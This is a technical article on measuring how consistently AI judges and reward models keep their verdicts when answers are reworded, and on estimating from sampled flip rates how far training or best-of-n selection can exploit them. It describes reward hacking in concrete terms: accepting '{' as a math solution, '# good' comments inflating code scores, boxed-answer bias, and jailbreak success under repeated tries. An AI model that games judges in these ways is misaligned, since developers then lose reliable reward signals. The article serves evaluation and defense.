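# Average-case and worst-case invariance of AI judges when something searches for verdict flips

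## What a judge's invariance is and two ways to measure it

An AI judge is a model that grades another model's output. It reads an answer, usually with the question and some grading instructions, and returns a verdict, which can be accept or reject, a preference between two answers, or a number. Reward models, which developers train to score text, are also judges. AI judges became common because human grading is slow and expensive. Lambert (2025) estimates in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that one human preference label costs about a dollar or more, while a label from a leading AI model costs less than a cent.

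*SANE* (Ludwick and Hsiao, 2026) describes how developers now use judges to assign benchmark scores, pick fine-tuning data, decide whether a model is fit to deploy and supply the reward signal in training. Training differs from the other uses because the model being graded changes in response to the verdicts. The training pipeline in the model report *Thomson* (2026) uses exact checks wherever a program can verify the outcome, such as whether the model called a tool correctly, and uses judges for qualities that no program can verify, such as the completeness and style of a written report.

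A good judge responds to an answer's content and ignores its presentation. The invariance test checks only whether the judge ignores presentation. A tester records the judge's verdict on an answer, rewrites the answer without changing anything the judge should grade, and asks for a new verdict. If the two verdicts differ, the tester counts a flip. The tester doesn't need to know which verdict is right. Software engineers call this approach metamorphic testing, and they use it when they don't know the correct output but do know how two outputs should relate.

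### One answer and three rewrites

*reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025), a test suite for reward models, uses the prompt "Name two animal species that live in the ocean." One answer is "Dolphin and shark." Three of its rewrites are "Shark and dolphin.", the original with a stray space before the full stop, and the original with ten quotation marks on either side. Suppose a judge accepts the original and the first two rewrites but rejects the version in quotation marks. The tester has found one flip in three tries.

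Whether that flip counts against the judge depends on what the judge is for. Wu and colleagues concede that the quotation marks could be seen as worse style and justify a lower score, so they apply each rewrite to both a good answer and a bad one and check whether the judge still ranks the good one higher. Ludwick and Hsiao similarly note that formatting is irrelevant to a judge of factual faithfulness but quite relevant to a judge of professionalism. Rewrites can also be faulty. In an audit in *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026), a comparison of judge models, between 83% and 100% of rewrites of most kinds passed, but only 6% of those that added a quotation from an authority did.

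A judge may also give different verdicts on identical input. In *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, Weng, Feng and Xie (2026) measure this "jitter" by running the same prompt three times, then subtract it from the flip rate under rewriting to get an excess flip rate. Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026) make a similar correction in *JudgeSense*, but warn that it can make an erratic judge look stable, because a judge that often disagrees with itself has little agreement left to lose. They don't interpret results where the judge's self-agreement is below 0.90.

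### The measures in symbols

Write x for an item (a question with its answer), J(x) for the judge's verdict on it, and r(x) for the item after a rewrite r. The flip indicator is

F(x, r) = 1 if J(r(x)) ≠ J(x), and 0 otherwise.

The tester has some procedure for drawing rewrites, which amounts to a probability distribution D. The item flip probability is the chance that one draw flips the verdict on that item:

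θ(x) = Pr[F(x, r) = 1], with r drawn from D.

In the dolphin example, a tester who picks each of the three rewrites with equal probability gets θ = 1/3. A tester who picks the reordering 90% of the time, the stray space 9% and the quotation marks 1% gets θ = 0.01, even though the judge and the rewrite that flips its verdict are the same.

Three measures for a whole test set follow. Average-case invariance is the share of sampled item-and-rewrite pairs on which the verdict holds. Its expected value is

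A = 1 − E[θ(x)], averaged over items.

Worst-of-N invariance is the share of items that survive N sampled rewrites without a single flip. If the draws are independent, its expected value is

W(N) = E[(1 − θ(x))^N].

Worst-case invariance drops the sampling of rewrites altogether. For a stated set S of allowed rewrites,

W(S) = Pr[F(x, r) = 0 for every r in S], taken over items.

With N = 1, worst-of-N invariance equals average-case invariance. It can only fall as N grows, and it cannot fall below worst-case invariance as long as every draw comes from S. It may never fall that far, however large N is. For example, if D never produces the quotation marks, sampling from D won't show that they flip the verdict.

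The average in A is over items and rewrites, and the tester chooses both. The choice of items can matter as much as the choice of rewrites. Weng and colleagues drew 150 clear and 150 ambiguous cases from a benchmark in which only about a tenth of cases are ambiguous, because they wanted enough ambiguous cases to study. If a judge flips on 20% of ambiguous cases and 2% of clear ones (invented figures), its flip rate is 11% on a balanced sample and 3.8% on the benchmark's natural mix. Both figures are correct for their own mixture, so a reader learns little from "89% invariant" without knowing which mixture was used.

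The average also doesn't show how the flips are spread across items. One judge might flip under every rewrite on 5% of items and never on the rest, while another might have θ = 0.05 on every item. Both have an average-case invariance of 95%, but worst-case invariance is 95% for the first and zero for the second.

### Sampling, searching and training

A sampled test estimates θ and its average, which measure how often a random rewrite flips the verdict. With enough draws, these estimates are precise. Testing whether any rewrite in S flips the verdict usually involves directed search, in which each response from the judge helps choose the next rewrite. Finding one flip answers the question for that item. If the search finds none, a different search or a larger budget might still find one. Ruling out flips requires a proof or, if S is small enough to enumerate, a check of every rewrite in it.

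Most published tests sample rewrites rather than search for ones that flip the verdict. Weng and colleagues describe their rewrites as non-adversarial and contrast them with studies that search for worst-case inputs. Wu and colleagues designed some adversarial rewrites by hand, without tuning them to any particular model, and expect learned, targeted ones to do more damage.

When a judge is used in training, it also matters whether the model being trained will produce a rewrite that flips the verdict. Neither measurement is enough to tell, because S may contain a flip that the model never produces, and the model may often produce a rewrite that is rare under the tester's distribution D. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, observe that training can reinforce a flawed pattern only if the model produces it and the judge rewards it. They multiply the two rates to get a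 quantity called exposure. Training methods differ in how they lead the model to produce such patterns more often.

In reinforcement learning from a judge, the model being trained is called the policy, and it can be treated here as a probability distribution over answers to each question. In each round, the policy writes answers to a batch of questions, the judge scores them, and the training algorithm adjusts the policy's weights to make answers with better-than-expected scores more likely and the others less likely. As Lambert explains, the policy is not shown a correct answer at this stage, so it learns only from the scores. Because each batch of the judge's verdicts changes which answers come next, training behaves like a directed search. The search is also long. A single run by Lyu and colleagues lasts 300 steps of 32 questions with eight answers each, or 76,800 graded answers.

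**Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO)**, which Shao and colleagues (2024) introduced in *DeepSeekMath*, is a common algorithm for this. To get a baseline for "better than expected", it samples a group of answers to the same question. Each answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's mean reward, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. With eight answers and a judge that awards 1 or 0, a lone accepted answer has an advantage of about 2.5. If the judge accepts seven of the eight, each accepted answer has an advantage of only about 0.35. A mistaken acceptance on a question that the policy otherwise fails is therefore strongly reinforced. If all eight answers receive the same reward, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from that group. *Thomson* points out that, with a judge, the spread of rewards within a group reflects both real differences between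 answers and the judge's own randomness.

**Best-of-n selection** leaves the model's weights unchanged. The model writes n answers, the judge scores them all, and the system returns the one with the highest score. This is the simplest way to optimize against a judge, and a single overrated answer is enough to displace the good ones. If the n answers are random rewrites of one rejected answer, the system returns an accepted version whenever at least one rewrite flips the verdict. Worst-of-N invariance counts this same event.

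Researchers use KL divergence to measure how far either method has moved a policy. For a new distribution P and a reference distribution Q, it is the average of log(P/Q) over answers drawn from P. It is zero when the two distributions match, and its unit is the nat when the logarithm is natural. Best-of-n moves the distribution only modestly. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) gives the known upper bound log n − (n − 1)/n, which is 1.84 nats for 16 answers and 5.91 for 1,000. The true figure can be much lower. In one example in *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024), it levels off at log 2, or 0.69 nats, as n grows. Reinforcement learning usually moves the policy further, according to Lambert, so developers often subtract from the reward a penalty proportional to the KL divergence, which keeps the policy near the model it started from. Lyu and colleagues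 trained without such a penalty.

Holding a policy back is meant to prevent reward hacking, also called over-optimization, in which the judge's score keeps rising while the quality it is supposed to track stalls or falls. Some judges of mathematics accept just "{" or "Thought process:" as a correct solution, and a policy can learn to write those instead of solving the problem. These cases are a little odd but fit the definition of a flip. If a judge should grade only correctness, replacing a wrong solution with "{" should not change its verdict, since both are wrong. A tester who samples paraphrases will never produce that rewrite.

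### Which flips a policy can use

Training can reinforce only rewarded flips, which raise the policy's reward, so a flip from acceptance to rejection doesn't help the policy. Published rates usually pool the two directions. Bellibatlu and colleagues' agreement score is 1 for a pair of identical verdicts and 0 for any other pair, and the "robustness rate" in *To Jev or Not to Jev* is likewise the share of verdicts that don't change.

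The pooled rate can hide how often a policy would gain by rewording its answers. With an accept-or-reject judge, the rewarded flips are exactly the flips on rejected answers. Suppose a test set has 1,000 answers with one rewrite each, and the judge accepts 800 originals and flips on 1% of those, and rejects 200 and flips on 21% of those. There are 8 + 42 = 50 flips, so average-case invariance is 95%. Yet a policy whose answer has been rejected has about one chance in five of getting it accepted by rewording it at random. If the two percentages were swapped, average-case invariance would fall to 83%, but the policy's chance would drop to 1%. Some rewarded flips are harmless. If the judge wrongly rejected a correct answer, the policy merely learns to phrase correct answers in a way the judge recognizes. Telling that apart from hacking requires a gold label, which is a trusted verdict that the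 policy never sees.

Published rates also differ in which text the tester rewrote. A judge's input contains its grading instructions, the question and the answer, and the policy writes only the answer. *JudgeSense* varies only the instructions. In one of its pairs, the instructions use "factually correct" in one version and "accurate" in the other, while the statement being judged is byte-for-byte identical. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) also compares two instruction templates, and found that switching between them reversed the judge's majority verdict in 5 of 20 cases. Weng and colleagues rewrite the safety policy that the judge applies, which is a written rulebook, not a model in training. These results matter to whoever writes the judge's prompt, but the prompt normally stays fixed during a training run, so the policy being trained cannot exploit this sensitivity directly.

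Answer-side tests are more relevant. *Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026) changes an answer's blank lines, spacing and indentation, paraphrases it, and lengthens or shortens it, all of which a policy could do itself. *reWordBench* is a mixed case, since many of its rewrites alter the question along with the answer. Who wrote the altered text determines which side a test is on, so an answer that imitates the judge's instructions is still answer-side. Lyu and colleagues track one such pattern, a response that mimics a system prompt.

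### Invariance is not correctness

A judge has perfect invariance if its verdicts stay the same after every rewrite, even if they are all wrong. Bellibatlu and colleagues designed their score to work this way because they treat stability and accuracy as separate properties. The corresponding terms in measurement theory are reliability, which is the consistency of a measurement, and validity, which is whether it measures the right thing. A judge that accepts everything has average-case and worst-case invariance of 100%, because no rewrite can flip its verdict. Under GRPO, it would give every answer an advantage of zero.

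Careful testers therefore also run a test in which the verdict should change. Dev and colleagues rewrite a response so that it clearly breaks the grading rules but keeps its topic and structure, and they expect the judge to reverse its verdict. Weng and colleagues replace a strict rulebook with a lenient one, which catches a judge that passes the invariance test only because it ignores the rulebook. *To Jev or Not to Jev* includes a set in which the better of two answers contains an inserted fallacy. The verdict should change on this set, so a high robustness rate would mean that the judge often fails.

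## Studies that test judges on sampled rewrites

To measure an average-case rate, a tester chooses items, applies one or more kinds of rewrite to each, and counts how often the verdict changes. Four test suites from 2025 and 2026 work this way, but their percentages are not comparable because the suites rewrite different parts of the judge's input and define their scores differently.

| Test suite | Text that the testers rewrite | Size | What the score counts |
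|---|---|---|---|
| *reWordBench* (Wu and colleagues) | Question, answer or both | 28 kinds of rewrite, ten judges | Change in how often the judge prefers the better answer |
| *JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu and colleagues) | Grading instructions | 880 items, 25 judges | Agreement across two wordings, minus the judge's agreement with itself |
| Safety-judge stress test (Weng and colleagues) | Safety rulebook | 200 to 500 items per judge, five judges | Flip rate, minus the flip rate on identical prompts |
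| *Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev and colleagues) | Answer | About ten items per test, four judges | Share of verdicts that match a target label |

### How the choice of rewrites sets the result

Wu and colleagues started from RewardBench, a standard test set in which each prompt comes with a better and a worse answer, and rewrote its examples in 28 ways. Nine of these use fixed templates, such as adding quotation marks or encoding the prompt in a simple cipher. Ten imitate noisy input, such as typos, machine paraphrases and text converted to speech and transcribed back by software. The other nine target code, mathematics or safety questions. They tested ten judges that were among the highest-ranked reward models on RewardBench in December 2024. Seven score each answer separately, and three read both answers and pick one. For all ten, they measured ranking accuracy, the share of pairs in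 which the judge prefers the better answer.

The mathematics rewrite uses an accidental formatting difference in RewardBench. In every mathematics pair, the correct solution gives its final answer in a LaTeX box, and the wrong solution gives it after an "# Answer" heading. Wu and colleagues suspected that reward models had learned to prefer the box, so they swapped the two formats without changing the mathematics. One model's ranking accuracy fell from above 95% to 73%. Scores for the correct solutions fell and scores for the wrong ones rose, as would be expected if the models were rewarding the box. However, that model had the largest loss of the ten, and another gained a point from the same swap.

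The kind of rewrite makes an even bigger difference than the choice of model. These are some of the results for a single judge, the 70-billion-parameter Skywork-Critic:

| Rewrite | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| Put ten quotation marks on either side | 95% | 95% |
| Append a random Twitter handle | 93% | 93% |
| Swap two neighboring letters in half of the words | 92% | 88% |
| Paraphrase with a language model | 92% | 82% |
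| Swap the mathematics answer formats | 97% | 83% |
| Replace letters with look-alike characters | 92% | 59% |
| Add misleading comments to code | 99% | 42% |

Guessing would give 50%. This judge loses about nine points on average across all 28 kinds of rewrite, weighted equally. A tester who had tried only quotation marks, extra spaces, Twitter handles, web links and empty phrases such as "and true is true" would have reported a loss of less than half a point. Both figures are correct, but each depends on the choice of rewrites as much as on the judge.

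Wu and colleagues tested misleading comments by adding "# bad" after every line of the correct program and "# good" after every line of the wrong one. All ten judges lost accuracy, by 35 to 86 points. Skywork-Critic lost none when both programs had "# bad", so the contrast between the labels caused the drop. A policy that writes code could add "# good" to its own lines but couldn't add "# bad" to a competing answer. The benchmark doesn't test "# good" alone, so it doesn't show how much a policy would gain from adding it.

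Ranking accuracy also understates how many verdicts change. It falls when the judge switches from the better answer to the worse one and rises when the judge switches the other way, so the two kinds of flip cancel out. One model's accuracy rose from 71% to 80% when the testers appended a Twitter handle. At least 9% of its verdicts flipped, but this counts as a negative loss on the benchmark. Raw scores can also change a lot when the ranking stays the same. Wu and colleagues warn that this could destabilize reinforcement learning, which uses the raw scores, and they describe their accuracy losses as a kind of lower bound on the effect of brittleness.

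### Separating wording from the judge's own noise

Bellibatlu and colleagues give the judge each item four times, twice with each of two wordings of the instructions, to separate the effect of wording from the judge's own noise. They compute how often the verdicts agree across the two wordings, then subtract how often they agree when the wording is the same. A result of −0.10 means that rewording the instructions produces ten more disagreements per hundred verdict pairs than repeating them does.

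The 880 items cover four tasks. The judge decides whether a statement is true, rates a summary's coherence from one to five, picks the more relevant of two passages, or picks the better of two responses. For the last two tasks, the testers show every pair in both orders. They withdrew an earlier version in which the correct answer always came first and a judge that always answered "A" looked perfectly stable.

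Rewording reduced agreement on all four tasks. The average loss was 0.181 for coherence ratings, 0.057 for factual accuracy, 0.045 for response preference and 0.034 for passage relevance. Much of the gap between coherence and the other tasks arises because coherence is rated on a five-point scale, which has more boundaries for a verdict to cross. When Bellibatlu and colleagues merged the ratings into "high" and "low", the coherence loss shrank to 0.074. They also adjusted for several judges coming from the same developer and probably sharing weaknesses. After that adjustment, only the losses on coherence and factual accuracy were clearly larger than 0.02, the smallest loss they consider meaningful in practice.

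Subtracting the noise has a side effect, which is easiest to see with an accept-or-reject judge. Let p be the chance that it accepts a given item under the first wording and q the chance under the second. Two runs under the first wording agree with probability p² + (1 − p)², and two runs under the second with probability q² + (1 − q)². One run under each wording agree with probability pq + (1 − p)(1 − q). The average of the two self-agreement rates, minus the agreement across wordings, simplifies to

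loss = (p − q)².

Suppose rewording lowers a judge's acceptance rate from 80% to 40%. If the judge is deterministic and no verdicts flip the other way, it switches from accepting to rejecting on 40% of the items. The difference p − q is 1 on those items and 0 on the rest, so the average loss is 0.40. If the judge is instead random, and accepts every item with probability p = 0.8 under the first wording and q = 0.4 under the second, its self-agreement is 0.68 under the first and 0.52 under the second. Its agreement across wordings is 0.44, and the loss is only 0.16. The acceptance rate falls by the same amount in both cases, but the noisy judge looks much more stable.

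Bellibatlu and colleagues saw this happen with a real judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, which they ran both through a direct connection and inside an agent harness. The harness, which is software that runs a model as an agent, gave them no control over how randomly the model sampled. On coherence ratings, the judge's self-agreement fell from 0.998 to 0.684 inside the harness, and its agreement across wordings fell from 0.792 to 0.560. The gap between the two scores, which is the measured effect of rewording, shrank from 0.206 to 0.124 even though the judge had become less consistent by both measures. Their 0.90 cutoff for self-agreement, which is meant to avoid such misreadings, excluded 11 of their 98 combinations of judge and task.

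Weng and colleagues apply a similar correction to judges of AI agents. The judge reads a record of what an agent did, together with a written safety rulebook, and returns "safe" or "unsafe". The testers changed the rulebook's sentence structure, replaced words with synonyms, or moved the exceptions to the front. Three annotators had to agree unanimously that each rewrite kept the rules the same. Averaged over these three kinds of rewrite, the results were:

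| Judge | Flips on identical prompts | Excess flips under rewording |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 6.8% | 1.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.7% | 3.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 5.0% | 3.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1.1% | 7.6% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 6.3% | −0.8% |

Adding the two columns gives a total flip rate of about 8% or 9% for GPT-5.4-mini, DeepSeek and Gemini, so the three would look alike without the correction. But nearly all of Gemini's flips are due to wording, while nearly all of GPT-5.4-mini's are noise. The negative figure for GPT-5.6-sol, the only frontier-scale model in the test, means rewording flipped slightly fewer verdicts than repetition did. The two judges with the lowest excess rates are also the two noisiest, and some of their apparent stability may come from the side effect of the subtraction. Both still give the same verdict on repetition more than 90% of the time, so the distortion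 is probably modest.

Gemini's 7.6% also depends on how the tester counts malformed verdicts, which the model returned for about a fifth of the rewritten rulebooks. Weng and colleagues leave these out of the main figure, but counting every one as a flip raises the excess rate to 26.6%. A developer who trains against such a judge can't leave them out, since the training algorithm needs some reward for every answer.

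Dev and colleagues' *Judge Reliability Harness* doesn't correct for noise. It scores each verdict against a target label and doesn't compare it with the same judge's verdict on the original answer. A judge that was wrong both before and after the rewrite therefore loses as many points as a judge that flipped.

On Persuade, a set of school essays that judges grade from one to six, four judges averaged 37.5% on unchanged copies, between 35% and 52.5% on three kinds of layout change, and 60% on paraphrases. Dev and colleagues conclude that judges cope worse with changes of format than with changes of wording. These figures give no sign that layout changes made the judges worse, because the judges already had trouble with the unchanged essays and scored higher on two of the three layout changes. On Fortress, which tests for misuse related to national security, judges did worse on paraphrases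 than on layout changes. They scored 83% on unchanged copies, between 72.5% and 82.5% on layout changes, and only 57.5% on paraphrases. HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, gives a little more support for a format effect, since judges scored 68% on unchanged copies and between 50% and 62% on layout changes.

The samples are too small to settle any of this. With ten items, a judge that scores 50% has a 95% confidence interval from about 19% to 81%. The sample is also too small in the harness's test of agent records, in which the testers insert a violation that the judge should catch. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick each caught 14 of 16 violations, and Claude Opus 4.5 caught 11.

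### Fragile items inside a stable average

DeepSeek's excess flip rate of 3.5% is an average over three kinds of edit to the rulebook. Beyond the noise level, changing the sentence structure flipped 1.2% of verdicts, replacing words with synonyms flipped 0.6%, and moving the exceptions flipped 9.1%. Most of the excess therefore comes from one harmless edit, which the pooled figure doesn't show.

Flip rates also differ between items. Weng and colleagues describe a case in which an agent republished material from a public health website. DeepSeek showed no noise on this item with the original rulebook, calling the behavior safe in all three runs. It called the behavior safe again after the change of sentence structure, but unsafe after the two other equivalent rewrites, which changed synonyms and moved the exceptions. Human labelers had rated the item safe under both a strict and a lenient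 standard, so it was not a borderline case. In a test of 200 items with three rewrites each, these two flips add a third of a percentage point to the flip rate.

Depending on the judge, 18% to 43% of all flips in the main study involved an equivalent rewrite of a case on which the human labels agreed. Flips also cluster by subject. For example, DeepSeek's verdicts were most likely to flip in cases of unauthorized access, and Claude Haiku's in cases involving privacy or operations. A policy that trains mostly on one kind of task would face the flip rate for that kind, which could be well above the average.

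Different judges mostly flip on different items. For every pair of judges, fewer than a fifth of the items that flipped for either judge flipped for both, so a developer can't find one judge's fragile items by testing another. The low overlap also suggests that a majority vote among several judges would flip less often than the individual judges do, at least on rewrites like these.

These designs make it hard to identify individual fragile items because each item gets so few rewrites. Bellibatlu and colleagues try one pair of wordings per item, and Weng and colleagues try three equivalent rewrites. An item with a flip probability of 5% has an 86% chance of showing no flip in three independently drawn rewrites, which would make it indistinguishable from an item that never flips. The average over hundreds of items can still be accurate because errors on individual items cancel out.

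Pooling can also hide the direction of the flips. In a separate test, Weng and colleagues added irrelevant details to the rulebook, such as a version number and a review date. Across the four smaller judges, 43 verdicts changed, 35 from safe to unsafe. If a policy could cause the same changes through its own outputs, most would lower its reward.

### Reward noise and comparisons between judges

A developer who plans to train against a judge can reasonably use a sampled rate to estimate reward noise, if the rewrites resemble the variation in the policy's own answers. Suppose a policy writes eight equally good paraphrases of a correct answer, and the judge rejects one. GRPO gives the rejected paraphrase an advantage of about −2.5. If the rejection was random, updates like this tend to cancel over many questions and mainly slow training down. If the judge consistently rejects a certain phrasing,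 the updates add up and the policy learns to avoid that phrasing.

The total flip rate covers both cases, so it is the better guide to how noisy the reward will be. The excess rate is meant to isolate the part that depends on wording, and only that part gives the policy something to learn. Of the four suites, *JudgeSense* and the safety-judge stress test isolate it most carefully, but they reword text that the policy doesn't control. The *Judge Reliability Harness* rewrites the answer, which the policy does control, but doesn't isolate the effect of wording. A test for training would need to rewrite the answer, run the judge repeatedly on the original, and separately count the flips that raise the reward.

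Sampled tests can also compare judges, as long as every judge sees the same items and rewrites. The comparison may not hold for a different set. Among the seven *reWordBench* models that score answers separately, the one that was most accurate before rewriting lost first place after 18 of the 28 kinds of rewrite. When Weng and colleagues repeated their test with a second rulebook, GPT-5.4-mini's excess flip rate rose from 1.1%, the lowest among the four smaller judges, to 6.1%, the highest, while Claude Haiku's fell from 3.6% to 0.5%. Results can also change over time. In a later rerun with the original rulebook, Gemini's excess rate was 3.2%, down from 7.6%, and the testers note that providers may have updated the models in between.

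Bellibatlu and colleagues compared Qwen3 models with 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters and found that size did not predict a judge's stability on any task. Many of their individual results are also too imprecise to use for ranking judges. Of the 87 combinations of judge and task that they considered interpretable, 36 had an estimated loss too small for the test to detect reliably.

The four suites reveal little about rewrites outside their own lists, and Wu and colleagues expect targeted rewrites to do more damage. Their mathematics result hints at how much a suite's findings can depend on its list. They found that weakness because they noticed a formatting pattern in RewardBench and guessed that reward models had learned it. A tester who hadn't noticed the pattern could have sampled thousands of paraphrases and typos without swapping the formats. A policy can learn to exploit the weakness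 without anyone noticing the pattern, as long as it occasionally produces a boxed answer and receives a higher reward when it does.

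## What a sampled flip rate says about many tries

The simplest way to look for a flip is to keep sampling. A tester, or a best-of-n system, draws one rewrite after another from the same distribution D until the judge's verdict changes. Unlike in directed search, the judge's earlier responses don't affect the next draw. The tries are therefore independent, so we can calculate the chance of at least one flip in many tries from the flip rate for a single try.

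### When n tries produce no flip

Suppose a tester draws n independent rewrites of one item and none flips the verdict. If the item flip probability is θ, the chance of this result is (1 − θ)^n. The 95% upper limit on θ is the value at which that chance is 5%. Solving (1 − θ)^n = 0.05 gives θ ≈ 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. If 300 rewrites produce no flips, θ is below 1% with 95% confidence, and if 3,000 produce none, it is below 0.1%.

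These limits offer little protection against further tries. If θ equals the limit of 3/n, another n tries have a 95% chance of producing a flip. To be 95% confident that N further tries have at most a 5% chance of flipping the item, the tester needs about 58N clean rewrites, since log 0.05 / log 0.95 ≈ 58. For 1,000 further tries, the tester needs about 58,000 clean rewrites of a single item.

The rule also applies to the average flip rate if the tester draws one rewrite for each of n randomly chosen items. If none of 1,000 items flips, the rule puts the average rate below 0.3%. Each training run by Lyu and colleagues included 76,800 graded answers, so a flip rate of 0.3% would produce about 230 flips per run.

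Testing 100 items with ten rewrites each does not give the tester n = 1,000. Suppose the judge flips under every rewrite on 1% of items and never flips on the rest. A sample of 100 items has a 37% chance of containing none of the items that flip, in which case the tester sees no flips in 1,000 verdicts. A tester who set n = 1,000 would then conclude that the average flip rate is below 0.3%, when it is 1%. The safe choice is to count items, which gives n = 100 and a limit of 3%.

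### Three judges with the same average

For one item, the chance that at least one of N tries flips the verdict is

1 − (1 − θ)^N.

Averaging this over items gives the expected share of items that flip within N tries, which is 1 − W(N), where W(N) is worst-of-N invariance. The average depends on how θ is spread across items as well as on its mean. Consider three invented judges, all with an average-case invariance of 99%:

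| Spread of θ across items | 1 try | 10 tries | 100 tries | 1,000 tries | 10,000 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 on every item | 1% | 10% | 63% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 1 on 1% of items, 0 on the rest | 1% | 1% | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| Beta(0.1, 9.9) | 1% | 7% | 22% | 37% | 50% |

The Beta distribution in the last row is a standard way to describe probabilities that vary between items. Its mean is α/(α + β), where α and β are its two parameters. With α = 0.1 and β = 9.9, about half of the items have a θ below 0.01%, and 2.4% have a θ above 10%. The fragile items flip almost at once, and more of the others flip for as long as the sampling continues.

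A test with one rewrite per item can't distinguish these judges, because each flips on 1% of items. A second rewrite of each item makes them much easier to distinguish. Among items that flipped on the first rewrite, the second flips 1% if θ is the same for every item, all of them if the flips are confined to fragile items, and 10% under the Beta distribution. In a test of 10,000 items, the expected number that flip twice is 1, 100 and 10, respectively.

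Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, studied the same arithmetic in models' attempts at mathematics problems and in jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to get past a model's safety training. For each problem or prompt, the chance that every attempt fails falls exponentially with the number of attempts. The share of problems or prompts still without a success usually falls much more slowly, following a power law. The paper proves that this happens when enough of them have a success probability close to zero. One model, Llama 3 8B, had no such group of prompts. Every prompt broke it within the sampling budget, and the share still without a success fell faster than any power law.

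A forecast of a judge's flips over 1,000 tries depends heavily on how many items have a θ near 0.001, because items far above that value will already have flipped and items far below it mostly won't flip. A test with a few rewrites per item will seldom produce a flip on the items near 0.001.

### How flips are spread in real judges

Evidence from real judges suggests that flips are concentrated in a small share of items. In *Pinned and Still Unstable*, Ayyagari (2026) gave Gemini 2.5 Pro the same comparisons ten times each, with the model version fixed and sampling randomness turned off. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark of user prompts, the average flip rate was 4.9% across all items but about 40% among items whose verdict changed at least once, which implies that roughly one item in eight accounted for all the flips. If every item had been equally unstable, many more would have changed at least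 once in ten runs.

The text was identical in every run, so this spread comes from the judge's noise, not its sensitivity to wording. The noise still matters for repeated tries, because a policy can gain from a noisy judge by resubmitting the same answer.

Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, tested typed decision models, which return a probability for each allowed answer instead of writing text. Most of their tests mainly flipped verdicts that the model was unsure of, so a judge's confidence may be an easy way to find items with a high θ. Their tests use up to 12 altered versions of each item. In one, they rewrote each of two answers in four emotional tones, which gives eight versions per item. Per-item counts could show how θ varies across items, which the pooled robustness rate doesn't show. Because the versions come from a fixed list,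 testing them all shows whether any of them flips an item, but gives no basis for predicting what a fifth tone would do.

A developer needs to measure the spread separately for each judge. In the study by Weng and colleagues, even two judges that agreed on 87.5% of the original verdicts mostly flipped on different items.

### Estimating risk from a few rewrites per item

A tester with at least N rewrites per item can estimate the risk from N tries without assuming anything about the spread. Suppose k of an item's n rewrites flipped the verdict. The estimated chance that N tries all leave it unchanged is the share of N-sized subsets of those rewrites that contain no flip, or C(n − k, N) / C(n, N), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. With one flip in ten rewrites, the estimate for five tries is 126/252, or 50%. Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient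 Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, point out that this estimator doesn't work when N is larger than n. A tester with ten rewrites per item can use it for up to ten tries but must extrapolate to estimate the risk from 1,000.

Extrapolating by putting each item's observed flip rate into 1 − (1 − θ)^N underestimates the chance of a flip within N tries, mainly because of the items that haven't flipped yet. An item with θ = 0.001 has a 90% chance of showing no flip in 100 tries. If it shows none, its observed rate is zero and the formula gives it no chance of ever flipping, although its true chance of flipping within 1,000 tries is 63%.

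The beta-binomial estimate avoids this by estimating the whole distribution of θ instead of a separate value for each item. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, assume that θ follows a Beta distribution and count the successes in n tries on each item. They then choose the α and β that make the observed counts most likely. In the notation for judges, the expected share of items that survive N tries is

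W(N) = β/(α + β) × (β + 1)/(α + β + 1) × … × (β + N − 1)/(α + β + N − 1).

Each factor is the chance that an item that has survived so far also survives the next try. The factors rise toward 1 because the fragile items drop out early. For large N, the surviving share shrinks in proportion to N^(−α), so a tester can also start from the share that survived the n observed tries and extrapolate:

W(N) ≈ W(n) × (n/N)^α.

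Feng and colleagues found that this second version usually worked best. They tested it on 159 harmful requests with three jailbreak methods, two target models and two judges of success. From 100 tries per request, they predicted the share of requests that would succeed within 1,000 tries and compared it with the share measured from a much larger sample. The second version's average error was 1.66 percentage points, against 12.04 for the method that uses each request's observed rate. In one of the harder cases, the true share was 89%, the beta-binomial estimate was 83% and the simpler method's estimate was 67%.

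Their results also include a real case where the order reverses as tries accumulate. Against GPT-4.1-mini, a method that adds a learned suffix to the request succeeded more often on the first attempt than one that randomly scrambles letters and capitalization. By 15 attempts, the scrambling method was ahead, and after 1,000 it had succeeded on 93% of requests, compared with 75% for the suffix. Similarly, a judge with higher average-case invariance could still be easier to flip in 1,000 tries, so a developer choosing a judge for best-of-n selection should compare judges at the intended n.

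The estimate doesn't need many rewrites per item. In a simulation with a total budget of 10,000 tries, Feng and colleagues estimated α most precisely with about ten tries on each of 1,000 items. Kazdan and colleagues save further effort by giving extra tries to the items with the fewest successes so far, since these matter most at large N. Someone testing a judge could likewise give extra tries to the items that have flipped least.

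The weak point is the assumed shape of the distribution. Suppose 10% of items have θ = 0.1 and the rest can't be flipped. The mean and variance of θ are the same as for Beta(0.1, 9.9), and ten rewrites per item would flip 6.5% of items, compared with 7.0% under the Beta distribution. These would be hard to distinguish with a test of a few hundred items. Yet after 1,000 tries, 10% of items would have flipped in the first case and 37% under the Beta distribution. Under any Beta distribution, every item eventually flips. Feng and colleagues describe an extension that adds a group of unbreakable items, but the size of that group is hard to estimate from a small sample.

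In the paper's data, the Beta distribution passed a goodness-of-fit test in nine of 12 combinations of method, model and judge. The forecast's remaining errors were more often underestimates than overestimates, and underestimates are worse for someone relying on the forecast.

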